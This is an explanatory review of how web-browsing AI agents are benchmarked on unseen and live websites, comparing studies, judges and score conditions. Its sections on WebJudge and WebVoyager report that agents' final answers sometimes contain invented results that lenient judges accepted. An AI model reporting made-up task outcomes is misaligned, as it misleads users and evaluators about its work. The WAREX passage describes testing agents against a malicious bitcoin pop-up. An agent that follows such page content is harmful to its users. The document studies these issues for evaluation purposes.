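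### Recreated websites and the problem of hidden overlap

An agent training on live websites can place orders or disturb other users. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) instead had GPT-5.2 rebuild real websites from screenshots, each with working pages and a database. This took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 per site on average. A program can check the database to see whether the agent completed a task.

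The target websites came from Mind2Web, excluding those that overlapped with the test splits of the evaluation benchmarks. After training on 97 recreated sites, two small models improved on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. Qwen3-4B rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, a gain of 10 tasks, and Llama-3.2-3B rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, a gain of 16 tasks.

One study's tests included 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which uses real websites. The study also compared its method with training on the Agent Data Protocol (ADP), which merges many agent datasets.

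| Model and training data | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, no training | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| ADP | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| Recreated websites | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| ADP | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| Recreated websites | 13.9% | 20.5% |

On Online-Mind2Web, the Llama agent trained on ADP came within one task of the one trained on the recreated websites. Chae and colleagues attribute this result to overlap, since ADP includes data from Mind2Web and similar collections. Saying that the ADP agent had never trained on Online-Mind2Web would be true, but readers would conclude that the benchmark's websites were new to the agent, when some of the material may not have been.

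WebArena may have the same problem. ADP also includes data from NNetNav, a method for generating training sessions, and Lù and Reddy list WebArena as one source of those sessions. If ADP contains the sessions from WebArena, neither column is a clean test for an agent trained on it. Weasel's results may also be affected, because Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues used NNetNav as a second source of training data. Their results with AgentTrek are safer evidence of transfer.

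Overlap between training and test websites does not always raise an agent's score. The same ADP data lowered Qwen3-4B's results on both tests. Chae and colleagues found that the mixed data made it harder for Qwen models to reason coherently and keep to the expected action format.

It is also hard to check how thoroughly Chae and colleagues removed overlap from their training set. They report recreating 149 websites, but their error analysis counts 136 attempted sites, of which 39 failed, leaving the 97 they trained on. Online-Mind2Web also has 136 websites. This may be a coincidence, but a list of the training sites beside the test sites would show whether the two sets overlap.

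When an agent is trained on copies of real websites, it is unclear whether the originals count as new websites. In *WebFactory*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on ten artificial websites and tested it on the real Amazon, Airbnb and Booking. Its average success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.4%. GUI-R1-3B, a similar agent trained on human-labelled data, reached 37.0%.

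Fan and colleagues call the three real websites previously unseen, but they describe their training environment, which covers online shopping and travel planning, as a faithful replica of production websites. If the training shop imitates Amazon, the agent has practised on a copy of the site it is tested on. The result would still show that practice on a copy works on the original, but not how the agent copes with a shop of a different design. They also used only three real websites, with 30 tasks on each.

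The range of artificial websites is growing quickly. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter agent on thousands of environments, using both saved responses from real websites and sites written by a language model. The agent outperformed open models of similar size on several benchmarks. As such training sets grow, researchers will find it harder to check by hand which test websites an agent has already encountered in some form.

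### One or two demonstrations from the test website

Some agents get help with a new website just before the test. In *AdaptAgent*, Verma and colleagues gave GPT-4o one human demonstration, usually from the website or domain they then tested it on.

They trained CogAgent, the open model, by a different method called meta-learning. In each round, the model practises on two tasks from a website and then faces two others, one of them from a different site in the same domain. The training adjusts the model's starting point so that such brief practice helps it more. Before the test, the model gets two demonstrations from each new website or, for Cross-Domain, from each new domain. These are the step success rates on Mind2Web:

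| Agent | Cross-Task | Cross-Website | Cross-Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no demonstration | 56.3% | 49.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o, one demonstration | 60.4% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| CogAgent, ordinary fine-tuning on 292 tasks | 50.3% | 44.3% | 52.2% |
| CogAgent, meta-learning on 292 tasks, then two demonstrations | 53.3% | 55.4% | 57.3% |

(Cross-Task is the amended version without near-copies of training tasks. CogAgent received no demonstrations for it, because it had already trained on those websites.)

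With the two demonstrations, CogAgent went from scoring lower on new websites than on familiar ones to scoring slightly higher. The demonstrations also seem to have helped much more than additional data from other websites. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 1,009 training tasks, instead of 292, raised the Cross-Website score by only 2.9 points, to 47.1%. Meta-learning itself accounts for some of the 11.1-point improvement, since it added 3.1 points on Cross-Task without any demonstrations.

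GPT-4o's improvement probably has less to do with knowing the website. On Cross-Website, the demonstration came from the test website, and step success rose by 4.0 points. On Cross-Domain, Verma and colleagues used one demonstration for a whole domain, so it usually came from a different website, yet step success still rose by 3.7 points. The demonstration may have mainly taught GPT-4o how to format its answers or which of several reasonable actions the annotators tended to choose.

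Even with this help, few tasks succeeded from start to finish. On Cross-Website, GPT-4o's task success rate rose from 15.8% to 22.5%, and CogAgent's from 10.1% to 17.0%. On VisualWebArena's working websites, the method raised GPT-4o's rate from 17.6% to 21.4%. Adding more demonstrations, up to ten, brought only small further gains in a trial on 30 tasks from each split.

### Is an explored website still unseen?

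An agent can also explore a website on its own before it receives any task. In *WebChallenger*, Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026) had software visit every website in their benchmarks and build a map of each. Starting from the home page, the software clicks each distinct element, records what happens and follows links to new pages up to a set depth. In a long list of similar items, it tries only one. A language model then summarises each page in a sentence.

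At Lucia's, the map might record that the "Reservations" link leads to the booking form and that the guests menu opens a list of numbers. When someone later asks for a table, the agent can go straight to the form, and the map already shows what is inside the menu. Hwang and colleagues reset the memory after every task, so the agent can't carry over anything it learned from earlier test tasks.

They measured the value of the map by removing it and running the agent on WebArena-Lite again:

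| Website | Tasks | With map | Without map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 46 | 56.5% | 43.4% |
| Forum | 21 | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| GitLab | 32 | 65.5% | 53.1% |
| Maps | 31 | 45.1% | 48.4% |
| Shop administration | 35 | 60.0% | 54.2% |

Hwang and colleagues report that the overall success rate fell 7.6 points without the map, from 58.8% to 51.2%. But their results for the separate websites add up to 86 successes without the map, which would be 52.1%, a drop of 6.7 points. Either way, the map helped most on the shop and made no difference on the forum. The small change on the maps website comes from a single task.

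Most of the agent's performance came from parts of its design other than the map. The same language model, GLM-4-32B, succeeded on only 19.4% of the tasks when used in a basic agent without Hwang and colleagues' additions. Their agent, which reads pages section by section and can fill in a whole form as one action, achieved more than twice that rate even without the map.

Whether a website still counts as unseen after the agent has explored it depends on what the test is meant to measure. The language model has not trained on the website, so a good result still shows that the system can handle a website outside its training data. But because the agent has already explored the website, its score does not predict how well it would do on one it opens for the first time when a user gives it a task.

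In practice, agents are used both on sites they have explored beforehand and on sites they have not. A company that books tables at Lucia's every week can have its agent explore the site once and use the map for months. A tourist who wants one dinner is more likely to send an agent that has never visited the site. A test could report scores for both cases, as Hwang and colleagues do in their comparison on WebArena-Lite. Their main table gives only the score with prior exploration, next to the scores of many agents that had not explored the sites.

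A demonstration gives an agent more information about the test than a map of the website does. AdaptAgent sees a person complete a task on the website or in the domain, while WebChallenger explores without any tasks. An agent that builds its memory by attempting the test tasks, as in the Mind2Web experiment described earlier, gets even more information. Labelling all three results "unseen website" would hide how much each agent knew before it started.

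### Tests built to be unfamiliar

When nobody can establish what a model has already seen, test designers can choose software it is unlikely to have been trained on. Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Running the Gauntlet*, argue that most benchmarks use popular applications and fairly simple tasks. Their benchmark, GauntletBench, has 100 tasks in five specialised web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer.

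In June 2026, the best agent succeeded on 19.1% of the tasks. People without expertise in these fields succeeded on more than 80%, so broken tasks or a need for specialist training can't explain the agent's low score.

The agents may have failed for reasons other than unfamiliarity, because Vysotskyi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that require following events over time, understanding graphics and reasoning about three-dimensional objects. An agent might fail in the 3D modeller because it has never used one, or because it can't judge from a flat image which of two objects is in front, a problem it could also have in software it had used many times.

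Researchers could separate the two causes by training an agent on some tasks in the 3D modeller and testing it on others. If it succeeded, lack of practice was the main problem, but if it still failed, the difficulty would lie more in seeing and reasoning about the objects. They could also set tasks that need only menus and forms in the same five applications. If an agent struggled with these, its difficulty would be with the software itself.

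*WebArena-Pro* is less extreme, with 300 tasks on 20 web applications in six categories, including some tasks that depend on audio or video. The best agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 37.0% of tasks with a limit of 50 steps, and no open model exceeded 27.7%. Because WebArena-Pro has more applications than GauntletBench, its result depends less on any one of them. But both benchmarks introduce new interfaces and new media together, so a low total score could reflect either.

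### Which results recur across studies?

The best-supported finding is that training on some websites can improve an agent on others. Lù and Reddy, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Chae and colleagues all found this using several model families and different kinds of training data. These studies are not fully independent, because three use WebArena for training or testing, and Lù and Reddy also co-wrote the Weasel paper. The gains vary too much for a general estimate. One model gained 18.2 points on WorkArena, while another gained less than two points on WebArena.

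More than one study also supports training on varied websites. WebGym provides the cleaner evidence, because removing subdomains barely changed how many different tasks the agent practised on. Chae and colleagues found that results generally improved as they added recreated websites, but each new site also came with about 50 new tasks, so we can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

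More training data alone does not reliably help. Qwen3-8B did worse on two benchmarks after training on all of AgentTrek, and Qwen3-4B did worse after training on ADP. Lù and Reddy found something similar when they replaced their teacher model, Gemini 3 Pro, with the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. Flash produced 22,707 training examples to Pro's 16,353, partly because its failed attempts were longer, but the student model trained on them did substantially worse on WebArena.

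Two studies, one of demonstrations and one of exploration, found that getting information about a website just before the test can help an agent. The evidence that two demonstrations can remove the drop in performance on new websites comes only from CogAgent on Mind2Web's ten Cross-Website sites. The evidence for exploration comes from 165 tasks, and more than half of the net benefit came from a single online shop.

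Several other results each come from a single study, including the large transfer from WebArena to ServiceNow (Lù and Reddy) and the move from ten artificial websites to Amazon, Airbnb and Booking (Fan and colleagues). The gap between people and agents on GauntletBench is too large for sampling error to explain, but it was measured on only one set of five applications.

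## Do results on held-out splits predict performance on live websites?

Nobody appears to have measured how well scores on held-out splits predict performance on live websites. The link is probably loose, because these splits test one step at a time on recorded pages, while users need whole tasks completed on live sites. Live scores have risen quickly. On Online-Mind2Web, a test on 136 real websites, the best agent completed 61% of tasks in 2025, and developers reported more than 90% in 2026.

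### What a live test adds

In a live test, the agent works on a functioning website, and a person or a program judges the result. Any route to the right result can count as a success, whereas in offline scoring only the recorded route does.

Mistakes do more harm on a live site, though, because nothing corrects the page between steps. If an agent booking at Lucia's picks the wrong date, that date stays in the form until the agent notices and corrects it.

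Websites also change, and some block automated visitors. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that nine of the Online-Mind2Web websites blocked the researchers' network, so the researchers dropped the 20 tasks on those sites. On the other sites, they ran one attempt at a time and waited two minutes between attempts, because bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased. A live score can therefore depend on the agent's network and pace as well as its ability.

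### From single steps to whole tasks

Multiplying the chances of the single steps gives the simplest forecast of task success, about 48% for seven steps at 90% each. Real agents can do better than this for two reasons:

| Assumption | Success over seven steps |
|---|---|
| 90% per step, independent errors, no recovery | 0.9⁷ = 48% |
| The same, but the agent repairs half of its errors | 0.95⁷ = 70% |
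| No recovery, but 100% per step on half the tasks and 80% on the other half | (1 + 0.8⁷) ÷ 2 = 60% |

The last row still averages 90% per step, but the errors are concentrated in the harder tasks. MindAct's results suggest that this happens in practice. It got 52.0% of steps right on Mind2Web's familiar websites, which would give a success rate of 0.8% on tasks of average length if errors were independent. It completed 5.2%, even though offline scoring doesn't let an agent recover from mistakes. Variation in task length also raises the completion rate, since short tasks are easier to complete.

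Live tests can show an agent recovering from its mistakes. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, watched OpenAI's Operator recheck the task's requirements and correct missing or wrong filters. This checking took time, and Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed. Some hard tasks took up to 44 minutes. Most of the other agents committed to one route and used about as many steps as a person, but they tended to get stuck.

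Retrying a task from the start also helps, within limits. Ai2's *MolmoWeb-8B* succeeds on 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks with one attempt and 60.5% with four. If the attempts were independent, four would be enough for 82% of tasks, so the agent must often fail repeatedly on the same ones. Retrying is also risky when an action has consequences. For example, an agent that tries four times to book a restaurant table may make two reservations.

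### Online-Mind2Web and the fall from WebVoyager scores

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web because they distrusted the high scores that developers were reporting on *WebVoyager*, a 2024 test with 643 tasks on 15 live websites. They first checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated recorded solutions. The final 300 tasks consist of 167 original ones, 24 rewritten ones, 34 from an earlier live version of Mind2Web and 75 new ones. They start each task on a specified website and instruct agents not to use Google Search.

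At least two people judged every attempt, and a third settled disagreements. Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which uses a language model in three stages:

1. It lists the requirements of the task, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
2. It scores each screenshot for relevance and keeps the important ones.
3. It decides from those screenshots and the list of actions whether the agent succeeded.

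WebJudge does not receive the agent's final answer, because such answers sometimes contain invented results. These are the success rates that people and two versions of WebJudge gave to the same attempts:

| Agent | People | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% |
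| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |

A judge like WebJudge is better at estimating a success rate than at identifying which tasks failed, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts, but the success rates it estimated differed from theirs by only 3.8 points on average. In *StructAgent* (2026), a similar judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 attempts. It wrongly passed seven and wrongly failed 14, so the success rate it estimated was only (14 − 7) ÷ 150 = 4.7 points too low.

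Human judges gave Operator 61.3% and Browser Use 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web, far below their reported 87% and 89% on WebVoyager. Neither test separates familiar websites from new ones, so this drop is not a generalisation gap. Xue and colleagues showed that Online-Mind2Web's tasks were harder by testing a simple program that typed a query into Google and opened one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic judge was also more lenient, because it read the agents' final answers and often accepted invented results.

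Longer tasks were much harder for every agent. On average, success fell by 31.6 points from easy tasks (up to five steps for a person) to medium tasks (six to ten steps), and by another 15.4 points on tasks of 11 or more steps.

Most of Operator's errors (57.7%) came from filters and sorting, and another 19.6% came from taking a wrong path through the site. It often overlooked a price or date limit or entered the wrong range, and sometimes missed an unusual feature that the task required. The offline results of Gan and colleagues suggest a similar weakness, since their model's performance dropped most on new websites when it had to select from a menu. Other agents in the live test tended to ignore requirements altogether and relied too much on keyword searches.

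### Why WebVoyager scores may not compare

Different laboratories ran WebVoyager in such different ways that a gap of a few points between their agents means little. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, audited all 643 tasks and collected the conditions behind the published scores. Five of the agents show how much these varied:

| Agent | Tasks | Judging | CAPTCHAs and blocks | Reported success |
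|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | Counted as failures | 73.2% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic, with human correction of failures | Unknown | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic | Unknown | 85.8% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | Three people per task | Unknown | 83.5% |
| Operator | Unknown number removed | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. The agent completed 89% of the remaining 588 tasks, or about 523. If it had failed all 55 removed tasks, its score on the full set would have been 81%. Human review could only raise the score, because reviewers rechecked attempts that the automatic judge had marked as failed or uncertain but not those it had passed.

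Other laboratories changed the tasks. Skyvern's developers relaxed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which spares the agent from searching several pages of results. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed, and researchers used different rules to choose new ones. Booking a hotel eight months ahead takes more clicks through a calendar than booking one for next week. Location also matters because some websites change their layout, language or cookie notices from country to country. Agent-E ran from India, but most laboratories did not report a location.

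*Back to Basics* directly measures how removing tasks can change an agent's score. One agent completed 60.3% of all 643 WebVoyager tasks, but 69.2% of the 536 left after the researchers removed impossible and outdated ones. The judge had accepted the agent's attempts at 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge was wrong. On Online-Mind2Web, removing the blocked sites raised the same agent's score only from 25.7% to 26.1%.

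Akkil and colleagues then wrote a stricter version with 535 tasks. It names the required website, calculates dates from the day of the test and allows another try only after an outside problem such as a CAPTCHA. Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported. Looser scoring may not explain the whole difference, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones. Their employer, Emergence AI, developed Agent-E and so competes with several of the audited laboratories, but the audit's main findings are based on the laboratories' own published descriptions.

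### Scores in late 2026

The best proprietary agents have now nearly solved Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8%, and Magnus Müller, the head of the company behind Browser Use, reports 97% in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. Müller attributes the few remaining failures to unavailable websites, ambiguous instructions and sites that have changed since the benchmark appeared.

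| Agent | Model and software | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, 2025 | OpenAI's own browser agent | People | 61.3% |
| BrowserForge-9B, 2026 | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B | WebJudge-7B | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4, 2026 | OpenAI's model, using screenshots only | Not published | 92.8% |
| Browser Use Cloud, 2026 | Browser tools and Python code | Browser Use's own judge | 97% |

The progress since 2025 is too large for a change of judge to explain, but the order of the top two agents is uncertain. On identical recordings of Operator, the success rate ranged from 58.3% to 71.8% depending on which model WebJudge used. The rules in OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* require o4-mini and exclude anything the agent wrote, and the group keeps a separate ranking for human judgements. Steel also warns in its own ranking, *Online-Mind2Web*, that the same agent can get different scores from different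 judges.

Müller did not use the original judge because Browser Use's agent can write code that extracts data directly from a page. That data may never appear in a screenshot, so a judge that relies on screenshots may treat a correct answer as invented. Browser Use therefore built a judge that is itself an agent and adjusted it to agree with people. OSU NLP's rule guards against the opposite error, in which a judge accepts an answer that the agent made up.

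Browser Use's development process also makes the score harder to interpret as a test on new websites. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly ran evaluations, looked for causes of failure and changed the software. Müller kept some tasks out of this loop and rejected changes that fitted only a single task, but reports that the loop tends to overfit. The 97% success rate shows that the agent can do these tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would perform on websites that played no part in its development.

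The software around a model can change the ranking too. On the *Online Mind2Web* page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-5 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 with SeeAct (42.3% compared with 36.7%) but fewer with Browser Use (32.0% compared with 40.0%). Each figure comes from a single run, so Claude's difference between the two programs could easily be chance, but GPT-5's ten-point difference is probably real. The leaderboard's maintainers have stopped adding models, and the newest entry dates from August 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to current ability.

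Open agents have improved quickly but remain behind. Tang and colleagues raised the live success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 29.3% to 38.0% by fine-tuning it on recordings from other websites. Ai2's *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that an open agent with 27 billion parameters scored 64.8% after learning from demonstrations and 75.3% after reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks on live websites and a model judged the results.

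Longer tasks leave more room for improvement. On Odysseys, a live test with longer and more complex tasks, the same agent completed only 46.0% of tasks perfectly, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5%. On Browser Use's own harder test, Claude Fable 5 passed 80 of 100 tasks, and a 30-minute time limit caused four of the 20 failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from the model's September 2026 launch, mentioned Mind2Web only to report that tasks now finished 1.9 times as fast.

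### The same website with faults added

When an agent fails a live test, the cause is often unclear because the website may have been slow, changed or down that day. Researchers can isolate these causes by keeping the website and task fixed and deliberately adding faults.

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, did this with a program that sits between the agent and the website and changes some of the pages on the way. It can be added to an existing test without altering the agent or the site. They introduced three common faults:

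- a ten-second network delay and an error page
- a server error, usually temporary
- a ten-second delay in loading the page's scripts, which leaves some buttons or images broken

Kara and colleagues ran agents built on GPT-4o on WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL, a set of imitation websites, and found significant drops in task success when the agents met problems that a person would normally get past by refreshing the page. They also tested a prompt that told the agent to refresh after an error. Agents usually closed ordinary pop-ups, so the researchers tried a malicious one that offered free bitcoin and led to another site.

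The 2026 version of *WAREX* adds a training experiment. Kara and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of agents recovering from faults, and its recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms. That could mean an increase from 10% to 19% or from 45% to 85%, and the second would help users much more.

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten working websites with 149 tasks and tested eight models on a clean version and six disturbed ones. Programs checked several milestones in each task, such as reaching the right page or completing a form. The scores are the percentages of milestones the agents passed, not task success rates.

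| Version | What changes | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 53.9 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| Code noise | The page's code contains decoys and broken-up text | 49.9 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46.2 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Distorted layout | Elements move, rotate or change size | 45.8 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
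| Double click, with notice | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| Double click, no notice | The agent has to discover the rule | 26.2 | 28.9 | 23.4 |

Graduate students passed every milestone in all seven versions. On the clean sites they averaged seven steps, while the agents averaged 62. When some actions failed, the students needed 10.3 steps, close to the 10.8 (7 ÷ 0.65) expected if they just repeated each failed action.

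The double-click versions produced by far the largest losses, but they are the least like ordinary websites, where a single click nearly always works. They test whether an agent can abandon a habit when the page stops responding as expected. Most agents did this badly even when a notice on the page gave the rule, though the notice raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by ten points. The 100-step limit probably lowered these scores further, since agents averaged 91 steps without the notice.

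Pop-ups are a more realistic problem. They cause an average loss of 10.9 points, which is similar to many of the generalisation gaps measured offline, and Gemini lost much more in the multilingual test LoWAgent. An agent that handles every unfamiliar page in Mind2Web could still fail when a pop-up appears, because the Mind2Web recordings contain few of them.

The best agents of late 2026 are newer than these models and may handle the disturbances better. The results still show that disturbances can change how agents rank. GPT-5.2 ranked fourth of eight on the clean sites but seventh when it had to discover that it needed to double-click.

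### When a website changes over time

Xue and colleagues checked a sample of Mind2Web tasks about two years after the benchmark's release and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. At a constant rate, website changes would make about 27% of the remaining valid tasks invalid or outdated each year. The true rate could be lower because some tasks may have been faulty from the start, but a test of a live website clearly needs regular maintenance.

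This measures how tasks become outdated as websites change, not how well agents handle the changes. To test the agents, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same tasks in an older and a newer version of a website. Both versions would have to work fully, but saved pages usually respond only to recorded actions.

TimeWarp comes close to testing how much an ordinary redesign would matter, because it has six designs of the same imitation websites. But it cannot measure this, since the designs imitate general styles from different periods and are not successive versions of one real site.

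A redesign can also make an agent's work easier. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) compares an ordinary version of a website with one redesigned for machine readers. Three models passed 74 of 150 runs on the ordinary version (49.3%) and 134 of 150 on the redesigned one (89.3%). On the ordinary version, the models often found a roughly correct answer but missed some details or conditions. The experiment used a single website that the researchers had designed to suit agents, so a 40-point gain is not typical of redesigns. But it shows that a live score can change a lot even when the agent stays the same.

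### Do the two kinds of test rank agents alike?

No study appears to have measured how closely the rankings of a broad group of agents on held-out splits match their rankings on live websites. Tang and colleagues tested models on Multimodal-Mind2Web's splits and on Online-Mind2Web, but they did so to evaluate their training data, not to compare the tests. Gan and colleagues combined the splits with working replica websites, not live ones. Zheng and colleagues had people judge SeeAct on live websites in 2024, which according to Xue and colleagues was the first such evaluation of Mind2Web tasks.

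Agents could easily rank differently on held-out splits and live websites. Suppose one agent gets 80% of steps right on a held-out split but never corrects a mistake, while another gets 75% right and repairs half of its errors. The first scores higher offline, but on live tasks with seven independent steps it completes 0.8⁷ = 21%, while the second completes 0.875⁷ = 39%. Writing code could also improve an agent's live results without raising its offline score. Müller describes adding Python as the biggest improvement to Browser Use's agent, but Mind2Web has only clicking, typing and selecting, so solving a step with code would earn no credit there.

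Even live tests can rank agents differently. Browser Use was two points ahead of Operator on WebVoyager, using scores reported by the developers, but 31 points behind on Online-Mind2Web, using human judges. A ranking from a held-out split might therefore match one live test and not the other.

Without a direct comparison with live websites, a generalisation gap on a held-out split is best treated as a warning. A small gap per step can become a large one over a whole task. If an agent gets 95% of steps right on familiar websites and 90% on new ones, and cannot recover from mistakes, its success rate over seven independent steps falls from 70% to 48%. A small or absent gap is less informative, because the agent may still fail on a live website when the site blocks it, a pop-up appears or an action has no effect.

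A high score on Online-Mind2Web may partly reflect familiarity with the sites, since the test covers popular websites that a model may know from pretraining. It also has no comparison group of familiar sites. WebGym comes closer to combining both kinds of test, since it uses live websites and excludes the test sites from training. *WebRetriever* (2026) also suggests that knowledge of a site matters. Agents completed an average of 21.1% of tasks on their own and 29.2% with a guide to operating the website. The guide may also have explained parts of the task, so unfamiliarity with the site may not account for the whole eight-point gain.

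Some evidence comes from actual use on obscure websites. A customer quoted by OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 portals for property taxes and homeowners' associations, and reported a 95% success rate on the first attempt and 100% within three. Earlier models reached 73% to 79%. These portals cover a far larger range of websites than any of the academic tests, but the tasks are probably much more alike, so the result may not carry over to booking a table or comparing flights.

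An agent's results on individual websites can also differ greatly from its average. In the stricter version of WebVoyager, Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, the Booking.com figure has a standard error of about eight points, so the difference is far too large to be chance. A business that needs an agent for one website would learn more from a few dozen trials there than from either kind of benchmark.
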